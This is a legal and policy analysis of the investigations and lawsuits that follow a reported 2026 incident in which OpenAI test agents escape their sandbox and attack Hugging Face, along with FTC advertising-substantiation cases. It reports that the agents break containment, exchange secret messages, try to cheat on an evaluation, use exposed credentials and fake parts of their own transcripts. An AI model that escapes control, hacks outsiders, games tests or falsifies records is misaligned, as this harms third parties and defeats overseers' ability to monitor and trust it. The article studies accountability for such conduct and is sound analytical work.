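In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, as Nolan reported at the time. The models ran as agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) in a test environment that should have kept them off the internet, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face. The state alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, relaying Politico's reporting, adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 secret messages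 and were looking for ways to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation.

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. It says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The company also says the incident didn't affect customer data or its services, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*. The lawsuit is mostly about whether OpenAI should have seen the attack coming and whether it misled people about how carefully it tested its models.

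### From a letter to a subpoena

On 4 August, a coalition of 15 state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI. They asked for all its material on the unreleased model, its internal reviews, how it discovered the intrusion, and other cases in which models had used exposed login details on outside services. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they also asked the company to protect employees who report wrongdoing and to stop the tests until it could show they were safe. OpenAI didn't legally have to comply with the letter, but the attorneys general warned in it that lawsuits might follow, and courts can punish a company that destroys evidence after such a warning.

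Alabama issued a subpoena on 21 August. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the state was investigating whether OpenAI had violated Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act or other consumer-protection laws. The subpoena defined the "July 2026 Intrusion" to include everything described in OpenAI's blog post about the incident and anything related to it (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). Covering related material is useful because investigators who know only what the company has published can't name the documents they need.

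Bonta had opened a formal investigation by early September and served an investigative subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He alleges that OpenAI gave him very little, describing its response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", some "self-serving" blog posts, and a few dozen redacted communications with outsiders (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to.

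Another of Bonta's allegations suggests he is exaggerating slightly. According to International Business Times UK, he says OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. An ninh Thủ đô adds that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. So OpenAI must have given the state some information that wasn't public, though a count of incidents is far less useful than the logs.

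If a company doesn't comply with an investigative subpoena in California, the attorney general can ask a court to enforce it. The judge checks that the attorney general has the authority to investigate the matter, that the demand is specific enough, and that the documents are reasonably relevant. The attorney general doesn't have to show that the company broke the law. A company that still refuses after a court order risks punishment for contempt of court.

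Bonta filed his lawsuit about seven weeks after serving the September subpoena. Enforcing the subpoena would only have got him evidence, while a lawsuit can also force OpenAI to change how it tests. But suing meant he had to commit to a version of events before seeing most of the evidence. He makes his allegations on "information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a party believes but doesn't know first-hand.

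### What the state alleges and wants

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sues the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He makes two claims, both under general laws.

The first claim falls under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful", "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, only that its statements were likely to mislead. He also alleges that OpenAI let agents into other organisations' systems without permission. For example, he says OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June,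 before the Hugging Face attack.

The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a whole community or a considerable number of people. Such claims usually concern problems such as pollution or blocked roads, although Californian cities and counties have also brought them against makers of lead paint. Bonta argues that unsafe testing's potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value.

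He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends on what counts as one violation. If each of 80 incidents counts once, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If every person who received a misleading statement counts, a million recipients could mean up to $2.5 billion per defendant. In an earlier case about misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, a California judge counted about 275,000 violations and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million, which an appeals court later reduced to $302 million.

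OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. Other labs have had similar incidents, but a company can't normally defend itself by showing that its competitors have the same problem. The argument may hurt OpenAI, because a risk that every major lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable. OpenAI could answer that the labs recognised the problem only after the attack.

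No court had ruled on any of this by mid-November. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a lawsuit. OpenAI may well respond first with a demurrer, an objection that the plaintiff would have no case even if every alleged fact were true. The judge would then decide, before anyone examined any logs, whether nuisance law can cover AI testing.

### Why the state used older laws

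Bonta's office says that California's laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices aren't new, even if OpenAI's technology may be. Suing under SB 53 would also have practical disadvantages. The law's reporting duty probably didn't cover the break-in, and unlike the Unfair Competition Law, SB 53 excuses honest and reasonable misstatements. It provides only for penalties, while Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models. If he accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, he might also face the same kind of argument over wording as in the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint.

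The drawback is that "unfair" and "nuisance" are vague. Under SB 53, a judge can at least compare a company's conduct with a written framework. Neither law here contains a technical standard, so the judge would have to decide how well a developer must isolate a test and how closely it must watch the agents. That decision could become an informal rule for every AI company in California.

The Unfair Competition Law also has an "unlawful" ground, which lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of almost any other law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, used this ground to sue OpenAI on 29 September, citing California's law against unauthorised access to computers. OpenAI says the suit has no basis.

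That law applies to people who "knowingly" access a computer, but it is unclear whose knowledge counts when an agent does it. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said that no human had directed the agents' actions. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told Politico that the law should still apply when an AI system does the hacking. This seems right in principle, but a court would still need to find a person at OpenAI who knew enough, or decide that knowing about the risk is sufficient.

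Bonta also has an advantage over LASST because the attorney general can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without showing that he lost money or property. Private plaintiffs must show such a loss, and LASST admits that it wasn't a victim of the attack. The obvious private plaintiff is Hugging Face, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said that the company lacks the time and resources for a legal fight. He asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead.

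### The 2025 agreement

Bonta had already signed a binding agreement with OpenAI in 2025, when he was one of the officials who cleared its restructuring. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays Politico, OpenAI had to make security commitments, including having an internal committee review the safety and security of each model.

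Neither of Bonta's two claims is for breach of this agreement, but the agreement could still be useful as evidence. If the committee discussed the unreleased model before July, its records should show what OpenAI's leadership knew about the risk. If it didn't, Bonta can ask why not. OpenAI might answer that the committee's job is to review models before release, and that this one was still in testing. Bonta could also bring a separate claim for breach of the agreement, which might be easier to prove than a nuisance because the duties are in writing.

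The agreement is a little awkward for Bonta too, because he accepted these safety arrangements only a year earlier. If OpenAI followed them, it can say it relied on a process the state had approved. That wouldn't excuse a misleading statement or a dangerous test, but it would make the company look less reckless.

### Was the escape foreseeable?

Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI called it "unprecedented" when it announced the incident. Both could be true, since an attack can be foreseeable even if nothing like it has happened before.

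Whether the attack was foreseeable matters more for some parts of the case than for others. A misleading statement violates the Unfair Competition Law even if nobody could have predicted the attack. But a judge setting the penalty considers how wilful the misconduct was, and the manufacturers' liability for nuisance in the lead-paint case depended on what they knew about the hazard.

The dispute involves several smaller questions:

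| Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Did OpenAI receive warnings before the attack? | Alerts, logs, staff messages and testimony |
| Were the models able to break out? | OpenAI's earlier test results, and new tests of the same models |
| Would a careful developer have expected a breakout? | Opinions of experts, and other developers' practices |
| Did OpenAI have to foresee this attack, or only some kind of escape? | None, because this is a question of law |

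In negligence cases, California courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. If the judge took the same approach here, the state wouldn't have to show that anyone expected 700 agents to attack Hugging Face in particular.

In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI said it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Bonta can use OpenAI's own statements against it in court. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also cites nearly a decade of warnings by the company about AI-powered cyberattacks. Those are much weaker evidence, because an engineer couldn't tell from a general warning about AI hacking that a particular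 test was unsafe.

OpenAI has since promised more isolated test environments and closer monitoring, but California's Evidence Code doesn't let a plaintiff use precautions taken after an accident to prove that the defendant was at fault. The rule exists because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix problems.

#### Getting the logs and testing the model

Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs. To find out which, the state needs to know whether anyone opened the alerts, because if nobody saw them, OpenAI may only have been careless.

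In discovery, the state can demand documents and written answers and question witnesses under oath. Suppose it asks for every alert from the test environment in the six weeks before the attack, and OpenAI objects that there are four million. The judge might limit the demand to the most serious alerts and a random sample of the rest. The state's lawyers could then ask the engineer on duty what he did when an alert came in.

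California's rules also let a party test or sample electronically stored information that the other side holds. They give Bonta a good argument for access to OpenAI's models, even though they weren't written for AI. SB 53 doesn't provide that access. OpenAI could object that testing its models is too burdensome or dangerous, and the judge would have to weigh that objection against the state's need for the test.

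The weights are among OpenAI's most valuable secrets, and the logs may describe security flaws that other companies haven't fixed. The judge can issue a protective order that limits who sees this material and where. For the weights, a sensible order might let named experts run tests on OpenAI's premises without copying anything, in a safer environment than the one that failed in July. But OpenAI could then watch the state's experts at work, so the order should also bar the company's staff from seeing the experts' logs.

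Secrecy becomes harder to justify at trial. California courts are open by default, and a judge who seals evidence has to explain why the need for secrecy outweighs public access. The model's weights would easily meet that standard, but an embarrassing message from an engineer who noticed a breakout probably wouldn't.

#### Rival experts

Each side will hire experts, who could disagree even if they accept the same numbers. Suppose each agent in the July test had a 0.5 percent chance of escaping, regardless of what the others did. If OpenAI had first tried 50 agents, the chance of seeing no escape would have been about 78 percent. But with 700 agents, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.995^700, or about 97 percent.

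The state's expert would say that OpenAI should have done this calculation before starting hundreds of agents. OpenAI's expert would say that engineers who had just watched 50 uneventful runs had no reason to suspect a 0.5 percent risk. The state seems to have the better argument, because 50 uneventful runs can't rule out a risk of that size and OpenAI's engineers would have known it. However, the agents worked together, so the true risk could be quite different from the formula's result.

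New tests also don't show that OpenAI knew its models could escape. If the state's expert reruns the July test and sees several escapes, this shows that the models could escape, and perhaps that OpenAI could have found out. But the expert knows what to look for, and OpenAI's engineers may not have known that in July.

The judge decides which expert opinions to admit. The leading California case is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), in which a small dental-implant company accused the university of mishandling a clinical trial. The company had earned about $100,000 in a good year, but its expert compared it with industry leaders, and his highest estimate of its lost profits was at least $1 billion. The trial judge excluded his opinion as speculation, and the California Supreme Court agreed.

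Under *Sargon*, a judge must exclude an expert opinion that relies on material no expert could reasonably use, that doesn't follow from the material, or that is speculative. The judge may not exclude an opinion just because the other side's expert is more convincing. An expert who inferred from the model's escape in a rerun that OpenAI must have expected the escape would probably risk having the opinion excluded. So would an OpenAI expert who called the attack unpredictable without having read the alerts.

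OpenAI might also invoke California's older *Kelly* test, which requires that specialists generally accept a new scientific technique before a court admits evidence based on it. If the test applied to AI evaluations, it could exclude a lot of evidence, since specialists still disagree about basic choices such as the harness and the scoring rule. The state could reply that running a program and reading its logs isn't a new scientific technique.

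Section 730 of the Evidence Code also lets the judge appoint an expert, at either side's request or on the judge's own initiative. The expert can investigate, write a report and testify, and the judge decides how the parties share the cost. Both sides can question the expert and still call their own experts, whereas a company under investigation by the European Commission has no right to question the Commission's expert in person.

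A neutral expert would be very useful for rerunning the July test, because the two sides could agree on the setup before anyone saw the results. Finding one could be difficult. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, published reports on the incident in August, so they know the facts but have already taken positions on them. A judge without technical training might also simply adopt whatever the appointed expert said.

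#### A judge, not a jury

A judge, rather than a jury, would probably decide whether the escape was foreseeable. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), officials sued a company over its advertising of a mortgage-payment service. The California Supreme Court held that the company had no right to a jury under the Unfair Competition Law, even though the officials sought civil penalties. It reasoned that plaintiffs in such cases mainly seek remedies, such as injunctions, that judges have traditionally controlled. Judges also decide nuisance claims when the government asks the court to end the nuisance, and a judge tried the lead-paint case without a jury.

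Having a judge rather than a jury decide the case probably helps with the technical questions. A judge can question the experts and spend weeks with their reports. If either side asks, the judge must also explain the main findings in writing, whereas a jury usually gives only a verdict.

The state has the burden of proof, so it would lose on foreseeability if the judge found the evidence evenly balanced. It could still win on the misleading statements. An appeals court would consider only whether substantial evidence supported the judge's finding. It wouldn't rerun the models or choose again between the experts, so a mistake about the 0.5 percent figure could easily go uncorrected.

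The case may never reach trial, because companies often settle with attorneys general first. A settlement could give Bonta the changes he wants much sooner, with a court order to enforce them. But OpenAI would probably insist on not admitting fault, which would leave open whether the escape was foreseeable.

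## The Federal Trade Commission and claims about AI performance

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers across the United States, roughly as attorneys general do in their own states. It has no AI safety law to enforce and relies mainly on section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". This lets it pursue an AI company for exaggerating what a model does or how safe it is.

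### The 2026 inquiry

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported that the inquiry had opened that summer. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that it also covers METR, which sells nothing to consumers. The FTC may simply want to know what METR learned, since Anthropic and OpenAI both used it to analyse incidents with their agents.

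The FTC sent its first formal demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC also wants marketing materials, which would let its lawyers compare what a company told customers in a given month with its own logs.

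On 26 October, the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify. It said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but didn't name them, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day, and warned them that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. By 4 November, the FTC had announced no action against either company and no dates for the testimony, according to *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (Infobae, 2026).

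Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has already commented on one of the main disputed facts, whether the AI systems acted on their own. According to Infobae, he told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed them following instructions instead. OpenAI maintains that no human directed the attack on Hugging Face. Both statements could be true, because an agent told to do well on a test may break into a company that nobody mentioned.

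### How the FTC gets evidence

The October demands were civil investigative demands, the FTC's version of an investigative subpoena. They can require documents, written answers and testimony. A company that objects must first talk to the FTC's staff, and can then petition the Commission to limit or quash (cancel) the demand, normally within 20 days. The commissioners decide the petition, although the demand came from their own agency. The FTC normally publishes these petitions, so a company that wants to keep an investigation quiet has a good reason to negotiate instead.

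If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a judge to enforce the demand, as California's attorney general would. Federal judges generally do so if the material is relevant and the burden is reasonable, so refusing mostly delays compliance.

It is less clear whether the FTC could use such a demand to test an unreleased model. The statute lets the FTC demand "tangible things" as well as documents. Those might include a copy of the weights, but the statute doesn't mention running a model on the developer's servers. The FTC can test a publicly sold model much more easily, because it can buy access like any other customer.

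Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to write reports for a study, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of breaking the law. In early 2024, the FTC sent such orders to Anthropic, OpenAI and three other companies about investments and partnerships in AI. In 2025, it sent orders to seven companies with chatbots, asking among other things how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). Companies must answer, and the FTC can go to federal court if they don't (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *The FTC Ramps Up Its Pricing-Related Inquiries*). The FTC's October 2026 orders about personalised pricing gave companies 45 days to respond (National Law Review, *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*).

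The FTC could use this tool to ask every large developer how it scores evaluation runs in which a model cheats, how many attempts it makes, and which harness it uses for published results. It would then know what careful developers normally do before it accused anyone of being careless.

Many FTC investigations end in a consent order, in which the company accepts certain duties, usually without admitting that it broke the law. The FTC publishes the proposed order for 30 days of public comment and then decides whether to make it final. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of a final order.

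If the company won't settle, the FTC can often choose where to bring the case. It can go before its own administrative judge, who hears the evidence and recommends a decision to the commissioners. The commissioners, who had to authorise the complaint, then decide whether it was justified. Or the FTC can sue in federal court, as it and 20 states did in October 2026 when they accused the retailer Dollar General of charging more at the till than on the shelf.

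### The substantiation rule

A company that makes an objective claim about its product must have a reasonable basis for the claim when it makes it. The FTC set out this rule in a 1984 policy statement on advertising. The reasoning is that a customer who reads "98 percent accurate" will assume that somebody has measured the accuracy, so a company that hasn't measured it misleads the customer even if the number is right.

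The evidence a company needs depends on its claim. If it advertises that "tests prove" something, it must have those tests. Otherwise the FTC considers the product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting better evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would think reasonable. Claims about a hospital tool therefore need better evidence than claims about a program that suggests recipes. A company doesn't need evidence for vague praise such as "a remarkable new model."

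Suppose a developer advertises that its agents cannot leave their test environment, and its only evidence is 50 attempts without an escape. Under the substantiation rule, the FTC can ask the developer for that evidence. It doesn't have to prove the claim false, which would require the model, a copy of the environment and probably several experts. Fifty attempts without an escape are compatible with an escape rate of almost 6 percent, so they don't show that agents cannot escape. The developer could have supported the narrower claim that no agent escaped in 50 attempts.

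The FTC has the burden of proof, but it only has to prove that the developer's evidence for its claim was inadequate. This partly makes up for the developer's control of the evidence, because a developer that produces no test results has little to defend itself with. The developer also needs the evidence before it makes the claim. If it makes the claim in January and first tests it in June, a good result doesn't make the January claim lawful, though the FTC might decide that the case isn't worth bringing.

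Good evidence isn't a complete defence, however. If a claim based on a careful test turns out to be false, the FTC can stop the company from repeating it, even though the company acted in good faith. But the FTC then has to prove what the product can do, which involves difficulties with harnesses and scoring.

The rule works differently for METR's and ARC Prize's results. If OpenAI advertised that GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, it could cite ARC Prize's measurement as evidence, and the FTC would have to argue that leaving out the harness and the 62.7 percent score misled customers. OpenAI would have a much harder time defending an advertisement that GPT-5.6 Sol could handle 71-hour tasks, because METR published that figure with a warning that none of its three estimates was robust, and OpenAI had seen the report before publication.

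The rule's main weakness for AI safety is that it applies only to a company's claims, so a developer that runs dangerous tests and says nothing about them has no claim to substantiate.

### Workado's 98 percent

Workado sold a program for detecting AI-written text. The company claimed it was over 98 percent accurate on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the FTC's notice in the Federal Register (2025). The FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent testing had found the program only 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text, barely better than chance.

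Suppose a teacher runs 100 essays through the program, and an AI wrote ten of them. If the program is 98 percent accurate on both kinds of essay, it flags all or nearly all of the ten and wrongly flags about two of the 90 that students wrote. At 53 percent accuracy, it flags about five of the ten and wrongly flags about 42 of the 90.

According to the complaint, as quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*, Workado's detector used an AI model that someone else had trained on abstracts of scholarly articles. Workado never tested whether the model was equally accurate on marketing copy and other plain text that its customers would submit. The claimed 98 percent accuracy could therefore be roughly right for academic abstracts. Workado's website had also claimed that the training material included blogs and Wikipedia, which the FTC called false.

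Workado needed to have tested its detector on ordinary text before it advertised an accuracy figure, whatever the detector's true accuracy was. If the two sides had fought over the true accuracy, Workado's lawyers could have argued that the texts behind the 53 percent result were too short or came from the wrong chatbots. Those are reasonable objections that experts could debate for months, but they wouldn't have given Workado a test of its own.

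The case ended without a hearing on the facts. The FTC's case page shows that the Commission received two public comments on the proposed order and replied to them. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the order's approval to 28 August 2025. The final order forbids Workado to advertise the detector's accuracy without what the FTC called "competent and reliable evidence". Workado didn't formally admit wrongdoing, but it had to tell its customers, in a letter the FTC drafted, that the FTC "says we didn't have proof". CyberScoop reports that Workado must also keep its test data and related documents for later review. The FTC could at least start from these records in any future dispute.

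### Pieces Technologies' one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same figure. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that an AI model generates.

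Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, called the figures "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they might have violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Unlike the FTC in Workado's case, he doesn't appear to have published his own figure or a test of the software. He and Pieces settled in September 2024.

To be 95 percent confident that the true rate of severe errors is below 1 in 100,000, Pieces would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe error in any of them. It had enough summaries to do this, having recently announced 5.4 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. But if a doctor spent five minutes on each of the 300,000, the review would take 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work.

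Texas would also have found it hard to disprove the rate. If the true rate had been 1 in 10,000, ten times worse than advertised, a state expert who read 1,000 summaries would still have found no severe error about 90 percent of the time. The substantiation approach is most useful for claims like this, where a moderate exaggeration could easily go undetected in an honest test.

The rate also means little unless customers know whether Pieces counted errors per statement or per summary. If each summary contains 50 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements is one per 2,000 summaries. Over 5.4 million summaries, that is 2,700 severe errors, compared with 54 if the rate is per summary. Customers also need to know who decides that an error is "severe".

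Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that the settlement requires Pieces to clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* adds that the disclosure must appear in all advertising that uses the metrics. Pieces paid no money. The agreement runs for five years, but the state can end it after one year if Pieces asks.

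In the settlement, Pieces denied any violation (Troutman Pepper, 2024). It also told HIPAA Journal that it believed strongly in its hallucination rate and that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. Hospitals can't tell from these statements whether the rate was right. No court ruled on the facts in either case, so judges have yet to decide how many summaries a company must check or whether it may rely on tests by the developer of the underlying model.

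### Who may find the facts

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court changed who decides such disputes if they don't settle. The Securities and Exchange Commission had used its own administrative judge to fine a hedge-fund manager for fraud. The court held by six votes to three that the agency must take fraud cases to federal court if it wants civil penalties, because the Seventh Amendment gives the accused a right to a jury.

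*Jarkesy* doesn't directly affect most FTC cases about a first deceptive claim, since the FTC usually seeks an order to stop rather than a fine. As in California, a company facing a request for such an order doesn't normally have a right to a jury. But deceptive advertising resembles fraud, so a company can argue that an in-house trial is unconstitutional. Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, raised this kind of objection to an FTC order about its "free" products.

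In June 2026, the Supreme Court decided a similar dispute involving the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies. The FCC had fined AT&T $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. Both companies paid and then sued, arguing that they should have had a jury trial.

The companies challenging the FCC's fines lost by eight votes to one. The court said the Communications Act allows a fined company "to do nothing", a passage quoted in A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC’s Power To Fine Regulated Parties Without Jury Trial* (2026). The FCC can't collect the money itself. The Justice Department has to sue within five years, and a jury then decides the facts from scratch. Radio Ink's *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect* (2026) says the ruling curtails the FCC's power even though the FCC won, because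 its fines turned out to be much less binding than it had implied.

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, pointing out that when AT&T and Verizon paid, no carrier had ever received a jury trial in such a case, according to Gorge News Center's *SCOTUS Delivers 8-1 Blow to AT&T, Verizon in $100M FCC Case* (2026). The FCC had also ordered both companies to pay within 30 days. Thomas has a point, because the right to a jury trial does little to protect carriers that don't know they have it.

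| Route | Who decides the facts | What the company faces | How a higher court reviews the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FTC's own procedure | The commissioners, after their judge's recommendation | An order to stop | Deferentially |
| FTC suit in federal court for an injunction | A judge | An injunction | Corrects only clear errors |
| Federal suit for civil penalties | A jury, if either side wants one; the judge sets the amount | A fine | Overturns only verdicts no reasonable jury could reach |
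| FCC fine, company pays and appeals | The FCC | A fine | Deferentially |
| FCC fine, company refuses to pay | A jury, if the Justice Department sues | A fine | Overturns only verdicts no reasonable jury could reach |

Congress could let a future AI regulator issue fines the way the FCC does. The regulator would test a model and announce a fine, and the developer could pay or make the government prove its whole case again to a jury. A developer that thought the test was poor would probably refuse to pay, and a final decision could then take years.

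*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference, the practice by which American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Courts must now decide for themselves what the statute means, although they can still find the agency's reasoning persuasive. The ruling applies to questions of law, not to an agency's findings of fact. TV Technology's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Levy Fines* describes this ruling and *Jarkesy* as part of a two-decade trend of the Supreme Court reducing regulators' power.

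For the FTC's inquiry, *Loper Bright* matters most if the agency calls unsafe testing "unfair". For that claim, the FTC Act requires substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI said it had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations. It is doubtful whether a hacked organisation counts as a consumer, and a judge would decide that without deferring to the FTC. If the FTC instead alleged that a company advertised safeguards it hadn't tested, the agency would have a much more familiar legal argument and could focus on the evidence.

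### Juries or agencies

Thomas objects to fines imposed by "the same agency responsible for prosecuting the law". The FTC's record gives this worry some support. In 2015 Joshua Wright, then a commissioner, complained that for nearly two decades the Commission had ruled against the company in every antitrust case it heard from its administrative judge, even when the judge had ruled for the company. An agency that brings only strong cases should win most of them, but that doesn't easily explain nearly two decades without a loss.

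Ferguson's remark about the logs is awkward for the same reason. In 1970, a federal appeals court set aside an FTC order about a finishing school's advertising, partly because the chairman had given a speech that seemed to prejudge the case. Ferguson spoke before the FTC had accused anyone, so his comment is less serious. But the vote on the October pricing orders was 2–0, so if he had to withdraw from a case against Anthropic or OpenAI, only one commissioner might be left to decide it.

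Jurors haven't taken a position in advance, and they are fairly good judges of what an advertisement means to ordinary people, which is often half of a deception case. The substantiation rule also keeps the technical question manageable, since jurors with no training in machine learning can understand that Workado never tested its detector on ordinary text.

Jurors would have more trouble with METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. If two experts disagreed about whether to discard the cheating runs, jurors might well believe the one who explained things better. The next developer would learn little from their verdict about how to score its own tests, and another jury could reach the opposite verdict on similar facts. An agency can choose a scoring rule and apply it to every company.

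This argument holds only if the agency has the expertise. The FTC employs technologists, but its commissioners are usually lawyers, and in Workado's case it relied on independent testing. Some agencies, unlike the FTC, include scientists in the body that makes the decision. For now, the FTC may contribute most by saying in advance what evidence it expects for common claims. For an accuracy figure, this could include the number of attempts and the kind of text tested. A jury could then decide whether the company had that evidence, and would rarely need to work out how good the model was.

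## Investigators and auditors from outside government

California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI gave him very little in response to his official demands. Yet by mid-August 2026, three private researchers had more than a thousand internal records of the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had invited them to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and methods. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research.

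### An investigation by invitation

The researchers agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI (2026) announced the arrangement the same day and said the results would inform its own technical report. METR took no payment, in line with its policy, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

The agreement listed seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions they had, and whether they tried to hide their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes would help.

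A regulator would want answers to most of the excluded questions. The investigation covered events from 26 June onward, and nearly all the records were from 7 July or later. But OpenAI traces the behaviour back to May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, and Axios reported that the company had found evidence that its own training may inadvertently have contributed. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the causes.

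### How the investigators checked for missing records

Wijk and colleagues couldn't search OpenAI's systems. They had to rely on OpenAI to provide the data they asked for, so they needed a way to find out what was missing.

The researchers had about two days for the first visit, which OpenAI had planned as the only one. They started with about 80 transcripts (full records of what individual agents did and thought) that OpenAI had selected. They received about 200 more during the visit and, late on the last day, a complete copy of a message board that the agents had used. In their first draft, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

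OpenAI invited them back in early August, and they used the message board to test whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack, and found the transcript of the agent that had written the message for only three of those 15. OpenAI then repeated the check on about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and could trace 25 percent of them. Both checks suggested that most of the relevant records were missing.

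For a third visit in mid-August, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, found with a simple search that the researchers could understand and check. This time the researchers traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them. They estimated that they now had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

A state's expert could use the same method in discovery. The company must store two records of the same events separately, so that the expert can check a random sample from one against the other to see how much is missing. The check also changed the findings. The researchers did not learn until the third visit that agents had faked small parts of their own transcripts, in about 7 percent of the cases. An investigation that stopped after two days would have missed this and treated those transcripts as reliable.

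### What they had to take on trust

The researchers couldn't run the model that was mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was probably a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the July test under different conditions.

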